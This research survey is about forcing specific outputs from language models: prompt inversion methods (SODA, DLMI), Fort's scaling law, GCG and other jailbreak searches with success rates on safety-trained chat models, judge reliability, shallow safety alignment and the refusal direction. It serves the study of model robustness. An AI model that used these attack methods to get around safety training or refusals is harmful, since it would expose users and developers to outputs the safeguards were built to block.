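Still, SODA's success rate falls far more slowly than the number of possible prompts grows. Trying 100,000 two-token prompts at random would cover 0.004% of the possibilities, but SODA always found the right one within 1,000 steps. Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 95.7% of prompts from children's stories and 87.6% of those from Reddit comments. With 100 restarts, it recovered some prompts of up to 17 tokens.

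These figures are for exact inversion from logits, which contain a great deal of information about the original prompt. Someone who only wants to make a model write "The cat sat" has no such logits to match. With 25 tokens of output text instead of logits, SODA recovered 3.6% of the prompts and GCG recovered 1.7%.

Those rates are low partly because the scoring counts a different prompt that produces the same text as a failure. Skapars and colleagues report that, for prompts of up to three tokens, 98.2% of the prompts SODA accepted as solutions for one-token outputs were not the original. The share fell to 48.8% for ten-token outputs and to zero for outputs of fifty tokens or more. Combined with the exact-match rates, these figures imply that SODA found some working prompt for roughly 40% of one-token outputs and 18% of ten-token outputs within 1,000 steps. When the target is long and the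 prompt very short, the original may be the only prompt that works, so weak inversion becomes almost as hard as exact inversion.

SODA also recovered six secret trigger phrases from a version of Pythia-1.4B that had learned to respond to them with particular bad outputs. It found each phrase within 1,000 steps, but the search had access to the logits that the trigger produced. An auditor who only suspected that a trigger existed would have much less information.

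### DLMI: adding noise and learning the temperature

Denamganaï and Subr designed their 2026 method, differentiable language model inversion (DLMI), for weak inversion. Like SODA, it keeps a list of scores z for each position, but it adds random noise g before forming the blend:

p = softmax((z + g)/τ)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. Adding it to the scores and picking the token with the highest result is equivalent to drawing a token at random with the probabilities that softmax would give. Using softmax instead of picking one token makes the draw smooth, so gradients can pass through it. The search can therefore try many variations on its current prompt while still using gradients.

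The temperature involves a trade-off. At a low τ, each blend is close to a single real token, but the gradients vary wildly from one draw to the next. A high τ makes the gradients steadier, but the blends resemble no actual text. DLMI learns a separate temperature for each position along with the scores:

τ = ε + τ₀(1 + tanh φ)

Here φ is the learned number, and τ can be anywhere between ε and ε + 2τ₀. Learning the temperature was the most important part of the method. An older approach with the same noise but a fixed temperature and no teacher forcing did barely better than a very weak baseline. The trade-off between variation and systematic error in the gradients was less clear in practice than in theory. Among fixed temperatures, 100 gave less of both than 1.

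Denamganaï and Subr tested DLMI on SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM3-3B-Base, with targets of 20 tokens, prompts of 10 or 80 tokens, and searches of 256 or 2,048 steps. To control the difficulty, they built each target from the model's own predictions. They started with no text and repeatedly chose a token close to the k-th most likely one, with k set to 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21. They made five targets for each value of k for each model.

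They scored a prompt by the longest sequence of tokens that the target and the model's greedy output share in the same order, as a fraction of the target. For the target "The cat sat on the mat", the output "The cat lay on a mat" scores 4/6, or 0.67. Only a score of 1 means that the search reached the target. The averages for ten-token prompts after 2,048 steps were:

| Approximate rank k of the target's tokens | SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM3-3B-Base |
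|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

DLMI reached 24 of the 25 targets exactly on the larger model, but only two on the smaller one, both at the easiest level. Scores on the smaller model dropped sharply between k = 1 and k = 6 and then stopped falling, although the later differences are not very informative with only five targets per level. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, scores were perfect or near-perfect, depending on the model. Longer prompts and longer searches both helped, and the extra length mattered most for unlikely targets. Competing methods rarely scored above 0.2 on these targets, even with 80 tokens.

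The prompts were gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and a model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. The ten-token prompts had perplexities from about 150,000 to 31 million, so the models assigned them lower probability than uniform guessing would. The prompts shared fewer than 20% of their tokens with the targets, so the models were not simply repeating them.

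SODA did poorly on unlikely targets in this comparison and stopped improving after about 200 steps. SODA's and DLMI's step counts are not directly comparable, because DLMI averages gradients from eight noisy draws at every step.

### Are larger models easier to invert?

The two research groups disagree on how model size affects inversion. Denamganaï and Subr found the larger model easier to invert. Skapars and colleagues found that size mattered little compared with prompt length and vocabulary size. Their method, SODA, did about as well on GPT-2 XL as on GPT-2 Small, which is about 18 times smaller. However, Qwen-2.5-3B was harder to invert than Qwen-2.5-0.5B for prompts of four tokens or more.

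The findings are compatible because the two tasks differ. A larger model might respond to a wider variety of strange prompts, which would help weak inversion but would not make one particular prompt easier to identify. Denamganaï and Subr also compared only two models, from different generations, so something other than size could explain the gap. Both groups fixed the number of steps, although each step takes more compute on a larger model.

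In work with soft inputs, larger models do better even after allowing for that. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, trained one input vector per text, stopping when the frozen model reproduced the text exactly or after 3,000 steps. They used passages from an English blog post and a Uruguayan university's Spanish-language website, the longer ones averaging between 210 and 240 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 passages. Of the 20 longer blog passages, Llama 3.2 3B reproduced seven, Llama 3.2 1B one, and GPT-2 none.

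For passages of 100 characters, the 8B model needed 147 steps on average and the 1B model needed 1,120. At the speeds Sastre and Rosá measured, that is about 18 seconds for the 8B model and 70 seconds for the 1B model. They used a higher learning rate for the 8B model, which may explain part of the difference.

### How much text a soft input can force

Kuratov and colleagues packed 1,568 tokens into one vector for Llama-3.1-8B, a process called cramming. Their test supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and then let the model generate freely. Average accuracy fell from 99.96% to about 40%, with a spread so wide that most texts must have come out either almost perfect or almost entirely wrong. In a related test, the errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, where a mistake disrupts everything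 after it.

Tarasov and colleagues then changed the training so that it added the target's tokens one at a time and continued only while the model reproduced the text perfectly. One vector now made the model reproduce 1,438 tokens on average, so the original figure was only modestly too high. When they restricted the search to 256 directions, the average rose to 1,697. The model had not changed, so the 1,438 average was partly due to the limits of the search.

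How much text fits in a vector depends more on how unlikely the tokens are than on how many there are. Kuratov and colleagues measured this in bits, where each bit halves the text's probability. A vector for Llama-3.1-8B could make up about 4,900 bits for novels, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. The model reproduced a text if its total improbability was within this limit. Fewer random words fit because each one uses more bits. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors at first. Sixteen vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens on Llama-3.2-1B, a little less than sixteen times the single-vector figure.

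Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers and found that capacity generally rose with depth. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. They describe capacity as rising steadily with depth and model size, but SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24.

When Tarasov and colleagues placed a vector that forces a text in front of the text itself, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning fell from 62% to about 41%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero. They conclude that the vector steers the model through the text without storing its meaning in a form the model can use.

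### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed a simple rule for how far this control extends. If the searcher controls a input vectors, the longest output they can force is

t_max = κa

where κ is a constant for each model. Fort took random tokens as targets, ran 300 steps of Adam, and defined t_max as the length at which success fell to 50%. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, κ ranged from 24 for Pythia-70M to 128 for Pythia-1.4B. So three vectors on Pythia-70M should force about 73 tokens. The rule also covers partial control. Using half of each vector's entries halves t_max, as does requiring the same change to produce two different targets in two different contexts.

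Kuratov and colleagues later obtained similar values with random words. One vector forced Pythia-410M to output 72 tokens and Pythia-1.4B to output 139, where Fort had measured 70 and 128. The results differed more on Pythia-160M, where Kuratov and colleagues measured 65 tokens and Fort measured 36.

Fort explains the law by counting bits. A vector in Pythia-70M has 512 entries of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so choosing 24.2 tokens takes 378 bits. The searcher therefore controls about 22 bits of input for every bit of output. Across the eight models, κ is only roughly proportional to vector length, because this ratio varies from 15 to 49. Pythia-2.8B, for example, has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ.

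The controlled vector can also be far from the target output. On Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still determined about eight tokens of output.

Changing prompt tokens gave far less control than changing vectors. Fort tried every vocabulary token in the first prompt position, kept the best, and moved on to the next position. On Pythia-70M, this took about eight prompt tokens to force each output token, or 0.12 output tokens per prompt token, compared with 24 per controlled vector. For random targets, no method could average more than one output token per prompt token, since there would be more targets than prompts. Fort's search therefore achieved about an eighth of the maximum. It made a single pass without revising earlier choices, so a better search might have done more. DLMI forced 20 output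 tokens with 10 prompt tokens on SmolLM3-3B-Base, but its targets were much more likely than random tokens, and the model was over 40 times larger.

### What the studies leave untested

Most of these experiments used base models, which have had no safety training. The main exception is Zou and colleagues, who used GCG to search for inputs that would make chat models produce harmful text. None of the studies compared a model before and after safety training. Sastre and Rosá also had a model reproduce offensive tweets from a research dataset, which it did perfectly, but they had no comparison model to show whether safety training would have made the search longer.

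Fort's figures suggest that training can affect how easily a searcher controls a model. Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and vector length, but κ is 43 for one and 78 for the other. Fort assumed that the number of input bits needed per output bit is the same for all models, but noted that training a model against attacks would probably change it.

The bit budget gives a rough idea of how far safety training would have to lower a text's probability to stop a soft input from producing it. If training made every token of a 100-token text a thousand times less likely, each token would need about 10 more bits, or 1,000 more for the whole text. That is well within the roughly 4,800 bits that Kuratov and colleagues measured for one vector on Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that safety training leaves the budget unchanged, which none of these studies measured. The estimate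 also doesn't apply to text prompts, which carry only about 16 bits per token and are much harder to search.

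## Are undesired outputs still reachable after safety training?

The direct evidence comes from chat models with published weights. On most of those models, researchers have found inputs that produce harmful replies to most of the requests they tried. They have had less success at forcing exact sentences, and on a few recent models their searches found almost nothing. The inputs they found were all text that a user could in principle type, so none of these results depends on soft inputs.

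### Exact sentences

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their two-part benchmark. One part contains 500 harmful sentences of 3 to 44 tokens, and a search succeeds only if the model writes the sentence exactly. The other contains 500 harmful instructions, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success.

With 20 adjustable tokens and 500 steps per sentence, the search made Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on ChatGPT's replies, produce 88% of 100 target sentences. It succeeded on 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had tuned extensively for safety (one passage of the paper gives 55%). AutoPrompt, the older method, succeeded on 25% with Vicuna and 3% with Llama-2.

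Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, ran GCG on harmless sentences as well. (This is James Zou, not the Andy Zou who led the GCG study.) They took 200 sentences from each of four sources and gave the search 20 tokens and 1,000 steps for each sentence. A search succeeded if the model's greedy reply contained the target. One success on Llama-2-7B-Chat was "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." These are the success rates in percent:

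| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Company emails | Harmful sentences (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

Of the four sources of text, harmful sentences were the easiest to force on all four models. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training may not extend to prompts as strange as those GCG finds. But the sources that were easier to force also had more predictable text on average, which could explain the order. Without results for the same models before safety training, it is also impossible to tell whether that training made harmful sentences harder to force.

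The search succeeded much less often on longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama-2. Some short targets also failed, such as the email opening "Hunter, Per your request."

Many of these failures came from the limit on prompt length. When Cherepanova and Zou allowed 30 tokens instead of 20, the success rate for Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 40% to 67%. The successful prompts were fragile, and fewer than 20% of them still produced the target after a single token was removed. Models given extra training to forget specific information were harder to force into producing it, but it was still possible.

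*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) examines how varied the forced outputs can be. The experiments mainly used Llama-2-7B-Chat and ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 steps. A 256-token prompt made the model reply with a chosen 15-digit number every time. A 64-token prompt made a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund, although its instructions repeatedly ruled out refunds. Other prompts ended the conversation at once or lengthened the average reply from 128 tokens to about 6,000.

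They chose these goals by hand, so the results show that a search can reach varied outputs, but not what share of outputs it could reach. Their success measure averages how much of the target appears in each of 50 sampled replies, so a score of 50% could mean that half the replies contain the whole target or that every reply contains half of it.

Geiping and colleagues conclude that free text input allows almost any outcome, and that developers should treat any output as insecure. This is sensible advice for someone connecting a chatbot to a payment system, but the claim about reachability goes further than the evidence, because the same paper lists goals that the search did not reach. The search had difficulty forcing a chosen reply using only emoji, and it never pushed the model's activations beyond the range of its number format. Longer target numbers also needed longer prompts, and the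 required prompt length may grow faster than the target length.

### Harmful replies

Zou and colleagues left each of 100 AdvBench instructions in place and ran a separate search for 20 tokens to add after it. Vicuna-7B then complied with 99% of the requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 56%, about the same as the success rate for exact sentences.

They then searched for a single addition that would work on 25 requests at once and tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Unless the new requests were much easier, the separate searches on Llama-2 must have missed many inputs that would have worked.

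*Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent average success rate, 89.41% across 18 models, with 100% on 11 of them. The requests came from HarmBench, a widely used test set. The attack searches for readable prompts, with a budget of 25,000 candidates, and accepts any reply that fulfils the request, whatever its wording. It uses the model's output probabilities but not its gradients, so it needs less than full white-box access.

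The average conceals large differences between the models. Some complied with many of the requests before any search began, as these percentages show:

| Model | Request sent as it is | GCG | Search by Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 46.3 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 15.7 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 20.5 | 78.7 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 28.3 | 51.7 | 100 |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.8 | 85.0 | 100 |
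| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 91.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | 84.5 | 90.3 | 100 |
| Average of all 18 | 43.4 | 69.8 | 89.4 |

Zephyr 7B, one of the 11 models with a perfect score, has had no safety training, so its score is not evidence about whether safety training removes outputs. The two Llama models are more informative, because they almost never complied with a plain request. The new search succeeded on 30% of requests for one and 45% for the other. Lian and colleagues add in a footnote that with a larger budget the rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose above 80%.

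The success rates may also be somewhat too high, because the search uses HarmBench's own classifier to decide whether a reply fulfils the request, and the same classifier apparently produced the final scores. A search that tries thousands of prompts against one classifier will find some replies that it wrongly counts as successes, along with the real ones.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, also dropped the fixed target and used gradients to search for any reply that a judge model would classify as unsafe. With 20 adjustable tokens and 100 steps, the attack succeeded on 85% or 86% of 100 AdvBench requests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, depending on which of two judges scored it. On 100 HarmBench requests, the same judges' scores were 61% and 72%.

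Success rates were lower on some other models. On AdvBench, the rates under the two judges were 67% and 65% for Qwen3-8B, and 57% and 60% for Gemma-2-9B. The abstract's claim of more than 80% success against recent safety-aligned models therefore holds for only some of the models in the study.

A hundred steps of this search also aren't equivalent to 100 steps of GCG, because each one includes an inner search for a suitable reply. Even so, the whole run on Llama-3 took 6.9 hours, while 100 steps of GCG took 42.8 hours and scored only 51% and 41%.

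The revised version of *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports figures in the same range, with an average of 78.1% over five aligned models and 88.7% on Qwen3.5-4B. Its experiments used a smaller budget than the about 256,000 model evaluations per request that standard GCG needs to do well.

These harmful-reply results show that, for most of the requests, some text led the model to a reply that a judge classified as harmful. None of them shows that a searcher can choose the reply's wording. The untargeted search shows even less, because one of its two judges is given only the reply and would count an unsafe answer to a different question as a success.

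### How much depends on the judge

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (July 2026), Cakar, Guan and Kehe show that scoring can have a large effect on results. They compared GCG with five searches designed to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. They ran each method for 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tried the resulting text on new harmful requests.

Between 76% and 91% of the replies contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals. But HarmBench's classifier labeled only 0% to 4% of them harmful, and another safety classifier labeled 0% to 9% harmful. Even with no added text, 39% of the replies lacked the standard phrases, though neither classifier labeled any of those harmful. The searches changed how the model replied but rarely produced harmful content.

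On the same requests, deleting the refusal signal from the model's activations produced harmful replies 62% of the time, according to HarmBench's classifier. The model could therefore still generate such content, though prompts alone may not be able to elicit it.

Lian and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 46% of requests to the 7B Llama 2 model, so the near-zero rates are not a limit on what search can do with Llama 2, either. They ran a separate search for each request, whereas Cakar and colleagues tested one shared text after a short run.

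A search can suppress the phrases on a refusal list without stopping the model from refusing. When Geiping and colleagues set the optimiser to make a set of standard refusals unlikely, Llama-2 models still refused, but in Shakespearean English. A judge that checks only for listed phrases would have counted those replies as successes.

Success rates also vary between judges that read the whole reply. Huang and colleagues scored their Llama-3 results on AdvBench with three general-purpose models. The success rate was 92% with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published 85.5% falls inside that range, but a reader could defend a figure well above or below it.

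### Searches that found little

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three chat models and had GPT-4o judge the replies. On AdvBench, the search succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B, and only 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Phrase matching would have put the first two rates at 93.3% and 68.7%. On a set of harmful programming requests, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3%.

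The three models differ in developer, safety training, and whether they reason before replying, as well as in size. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of size, to which Tan and colleagues attribute the decline.

Each search also had a small budget of 200 steps with 100 candidates per step. That is 20,000 candidates, less than a tenth of GCG's usual number. The reported success rates are averages over ten independent searches per request, but reachability depends only on whether at least one search succeeds. If 4% of searches succeeded, then between 4% and 40% of requests had at least one success, depending on how the successes were spread across requests.

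A faster search, which blends tokens during optimisation and converts them to text at the end, failed completely on one of Google's Gemma 3 models. Cakar and colleagues ran it for 500 steps on four sizes of Gemma 3. Judged by phrase matching, it succeeded 57.7% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter model, 33.6% on the 4-billion one and 0% on the 12-billion one. It scored 100% on the smallest model, but that model's replies had become incoherent. Phrase matching usually overstates success, so the 0% result clearly shows that the search failed to stop the 12-billion model from refusing.

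They point out that Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes this kind of search harder. That might explain why the rates are lower than for other model families. It can't explain the decline from 1 to 12 billion parameters, because all the Gemma 3 models have the same vocabulary size.

A search can also fail because it targets the wrong words. Many studies try to make the model's reply open with "Sure, here is". *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) examined how natural that opening is for different models, using a harmless request for a blog post about a programming library. Even for this request, the phrase was extremely unlikely from several models with extra safety training, probably because their training data contained similar openings.

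On such a model, a search that cannot force "Sure, here is" might fail just as badly for a harmless request, such as one for a lemonade recipe. Its failure is therefore little evidence about whether harmful content is reachable through another opening. Ordinary chat models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Huang and colleagues note that Llama-3 usually starts its answers with "Here", and they attribute part of GCG's slow progress on that model to the mismatch with the target opening.

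### Before and after training

No published study seems to have run the same inversion algorithm, with the same targets, on a base model and its safety-tuned version. A fairly simple experiment would be to repeat the test by Cherepanova and Zou on Llama-2 before and after its chat training, and check whether the success rate fell more for harmful sentences than for harmless ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much safety training affected the 55% success rate for harmful sentences on Llama-2-7B-Chat, if it had any effect.

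The closest evidence concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model is processing for a user. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, and the undesired output is a reply that follows them. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) traces one example through this training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GCG found a working input for the starting model after a limited number of steps. On versions from later in training, GCG's chance of success stalled near zero, and it failed on the finished model.

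A search that could also use intermediate versions of the model found an input that made the finished model produce the undesired output. In this one case, training prevented a standard search from finding such an input but did not make the output unreachable.

*Heads of Security* (2026) tests a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, with and without defences against prompt injection. The researchers allowed 5 × 10^18 FLOPs per attack, which limited them to 20 examples. The white-box search succeeded on 12 of the 20 without a defence, on 6 with one defence, and on 7 with another. Successes within this compute limit therefore fell by roughly half with either defence, though with so few examples, some of the difference could be due to chance.

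Both comparisons measure the effect of additional training on a model that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Learning to ignore an instruction in a document is also a different task from learning to refuse one from the user. The results make it plausible that refusal training works similarly, by making inputs that produce undesired outputs harder to find, but neither comparison tests this.

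### Most requests, or every output?

If a search succeeds on every request in AdvBench or HarmBench, extending that result to other requests is still a matter of judgement, because neither test was drawn at random from everything that developers want to prevent. Success on all of 100 randomly drawn requests would give 95% confidence that the search would succeed on at least 97% of the collection they came from.

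Each success also covers only one reply, so it doesn't show that a searcher could obtain any other wording. Forcing an exact sentence doesn't always show that the model knew it, because the prompt may contain the words. In a harmless example from *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, a model might write "over the lazy dog" because the prompt asks it to repeat those words or because the prompt begins "The quick brown fox jumps", and only the second case shows that the model knew them.

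Short prompts cannot reach every possible long output, by the counting argument. It is more useful to ask whether prompts of a realistic length can reach every output that a developer wants to prevent.

The exact-sentence tests come closest to answering whether undesired outputs are still reachable after safety training. Using 20-token prompts, Zou and colleagues failed to elicit 12% of harmful sentences from Vicuna-7B and 43% from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of those sentences probably need only a slightly longer prompt, as the harmless Wikipedia sentences did. For the rest, the tests don't show whether a working prompt exists.

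## What does safety training change inside the model?

Safety training makes refusals much more likely but leaves in place most of the knowledge and skill needed for undesired replies. This helps explain why searches can still force harmful replies from so many chat models. The evidence comes from the mathematics of the training objective and from experiments on models' token probabilities, activations and weights.

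### Why the probability doesn't reach zero

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores each reply y with a number r(y), and training raises the average score. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring reply every time, and the model would lose its variety and often its fluency. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximise as

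J(p) = E[r(y)] − β KL(p, p₀)

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of p's replies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over p's replies. It is zero when both models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as p gives more probability to replies that are unlikely under p₀. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

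Now define a reweighted version of the original model,

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p, p*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions match, so the best possible model is p*. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every reply that the original model could give keeps some probability under p*, however low its reward.

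Suppose a model can respond to a request for a lemonade recipe only by giving it or declining, and originally gives it 90% of the time. If giving the recipe earns a reward of −5, declining earns 5, and β is 1, the optimal model gives the recipe about 0.04% of the time. Halving β lowers that to about one in 54 million, which is still not zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) bases its training method on the same formula, so the argument also applies to models trained that way.

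In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call such training support-preserving because outputs that were possible before it remain possible afterwards. They also put filters around existing models and found that harmful output fell as the filters did more work, then levelled off above zero. The experiment only weakly supports the theory, because they detected harm by keywords and may have counted some harmless replies as harmful.

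A positive probability alone is of little use to an attacker, because the probability of a whole sequence can still be astronomically small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. But the formula describes the replies to one prompt at a time, while training averages the objective over a collection of prompts. Training does not directly constrain the model's replies to prompts unlike those in the collection, such as the gibberish that gradient-based searches tend to find. How the model responds to them depends on how well the training generalises.

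Training can also stall long before it reaches the optimum. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces that reply during training. A reply with a probability of one in a million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples.

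They demonstrated this by training DistilGPT2, a small model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limiting replies to two tokens. With replies this short, they could calculate the exact total probability of all replies containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this total quickly at first, then made little further progress. When they trained a second model to seek out bad replies, the total fell much further, with almost no reduction in average reward. The test used no KL penalty, so the penalty can't have caused the stall.

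### The first few tokens

Training can make a sentence unlikely by lowering the probability of every token in it, or of only the first. Consider the sentence "Mix lemon juice, sugar and cold water." If training makes "Mix" a million times less likely and changes nothing else, the whole sentence becomes a million times less likely. But once "Mix" is in the context, the model is as likely to finish the sentence as it was before training.

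Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real safety training resembles this extreme case, and called the problem shallow safety alignment. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Such openings greatly reduce harmful replies even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, according to GPT-4. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. With the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

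They then ran the base and chat models on the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the models' predictions at each token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When a reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with the first forty tokens.

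These results help explain why many searches aim only for an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". A search for an exact sentence has to get every token right, but if safety training barely changes the model's predictions for later tokens, most of the difficulty it adds should be at the start. The gap between refusing and answering at the first token, called the refusal margin, might therefore predict how much search a model requires.

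Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied shallow alignment by adding safety to the first few tokens of a model that had none. Their method, ALIGNBEAM, blends the next-token probabilities of a small safety-trained model into those of another model. It also starts three candidate replies and uses a judge model to pick the safest. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests on its own and 30.4% when ALIGNBEAM influenced only the start of each candidate. Three blended steps raised the rate to 92.7%, and going beyond six steps added little.

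Only part of ALIGNBEAM's effect comes from the helper model's safety training. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the safety-trained helper with its base version, the search over candidates still added roughly 25 to 52 points across the harmful test sets. The safety-trained helper added about 25 more. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which a blended opening is very likely to contain. One mathematics model needed twenty blended steps, because after six it produced a refusal and then the harmful answer anyway.

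### Why the training stays near the surface

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People rarely write examples in which a reply starts to answer a harmful request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply them either, because a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) uses gradients to explain why the opening of a refusal receives most of the training. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so it gives the later tokens higher probabilities than the opening ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 10% therefore gets a gradient 90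 times as large as one with a probability of 99%.

Their theorem assumes that the probabilities of later tokens approach 1. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off nearer 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The mechanism should therefore concentrate training on the opening to some extent, but it can't explain why later tokens receive almost no push. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests that early tokens also collect gradient from many parts of the loss, because they affect every later prediction.

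Different training can teach a model to refuse even after a reply has started harmfully. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. With forty tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the retrained model continued harmfully only 4.5% of the time. GCG searches on AdvBench still succeeded 19.0% of the time, down from 65.6% before the extra training.

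Later papers report similar changes in depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured about three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens as with standard direct preference optimisation, and the suppression extended far into the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before replying, which spread the changes across the assessment. Adversarial training and circuit breakers also aim to change more than the opening of the reply. Shallow alignment is therefore common with standard methods, but developers can avoid at least some of it.

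### The refusal direction

Safety training also changes the model's activations in a simple way. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed steering vectors at several positions and layers from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then picked the vector that worked best on separate test instructions.

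To remove this direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

where r is the direction, scaled to length 1. If r points along the first axis, for example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). With the direction removed throughout the network, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that such information could be dangerous.

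Removing the direction changed little else. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The models had evidently kept the ability to write the refused replies after safety training, since deleting one direction could not have taught them anything new.

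Besides editing activations, Arditi and colleagues tested how a text found by gradient search affects this direction. They added one such text to 128 harmful requests for Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal signal, normally strong on these requests, dropped to about the level seen on harmless ones, while random text of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the added text. Arditi and colleagues caution that they examined only one text on one model. Still, it is an example of an input that bypasses a model's refusal without any change to the weights.

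Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, unclear and impossible requests. The similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

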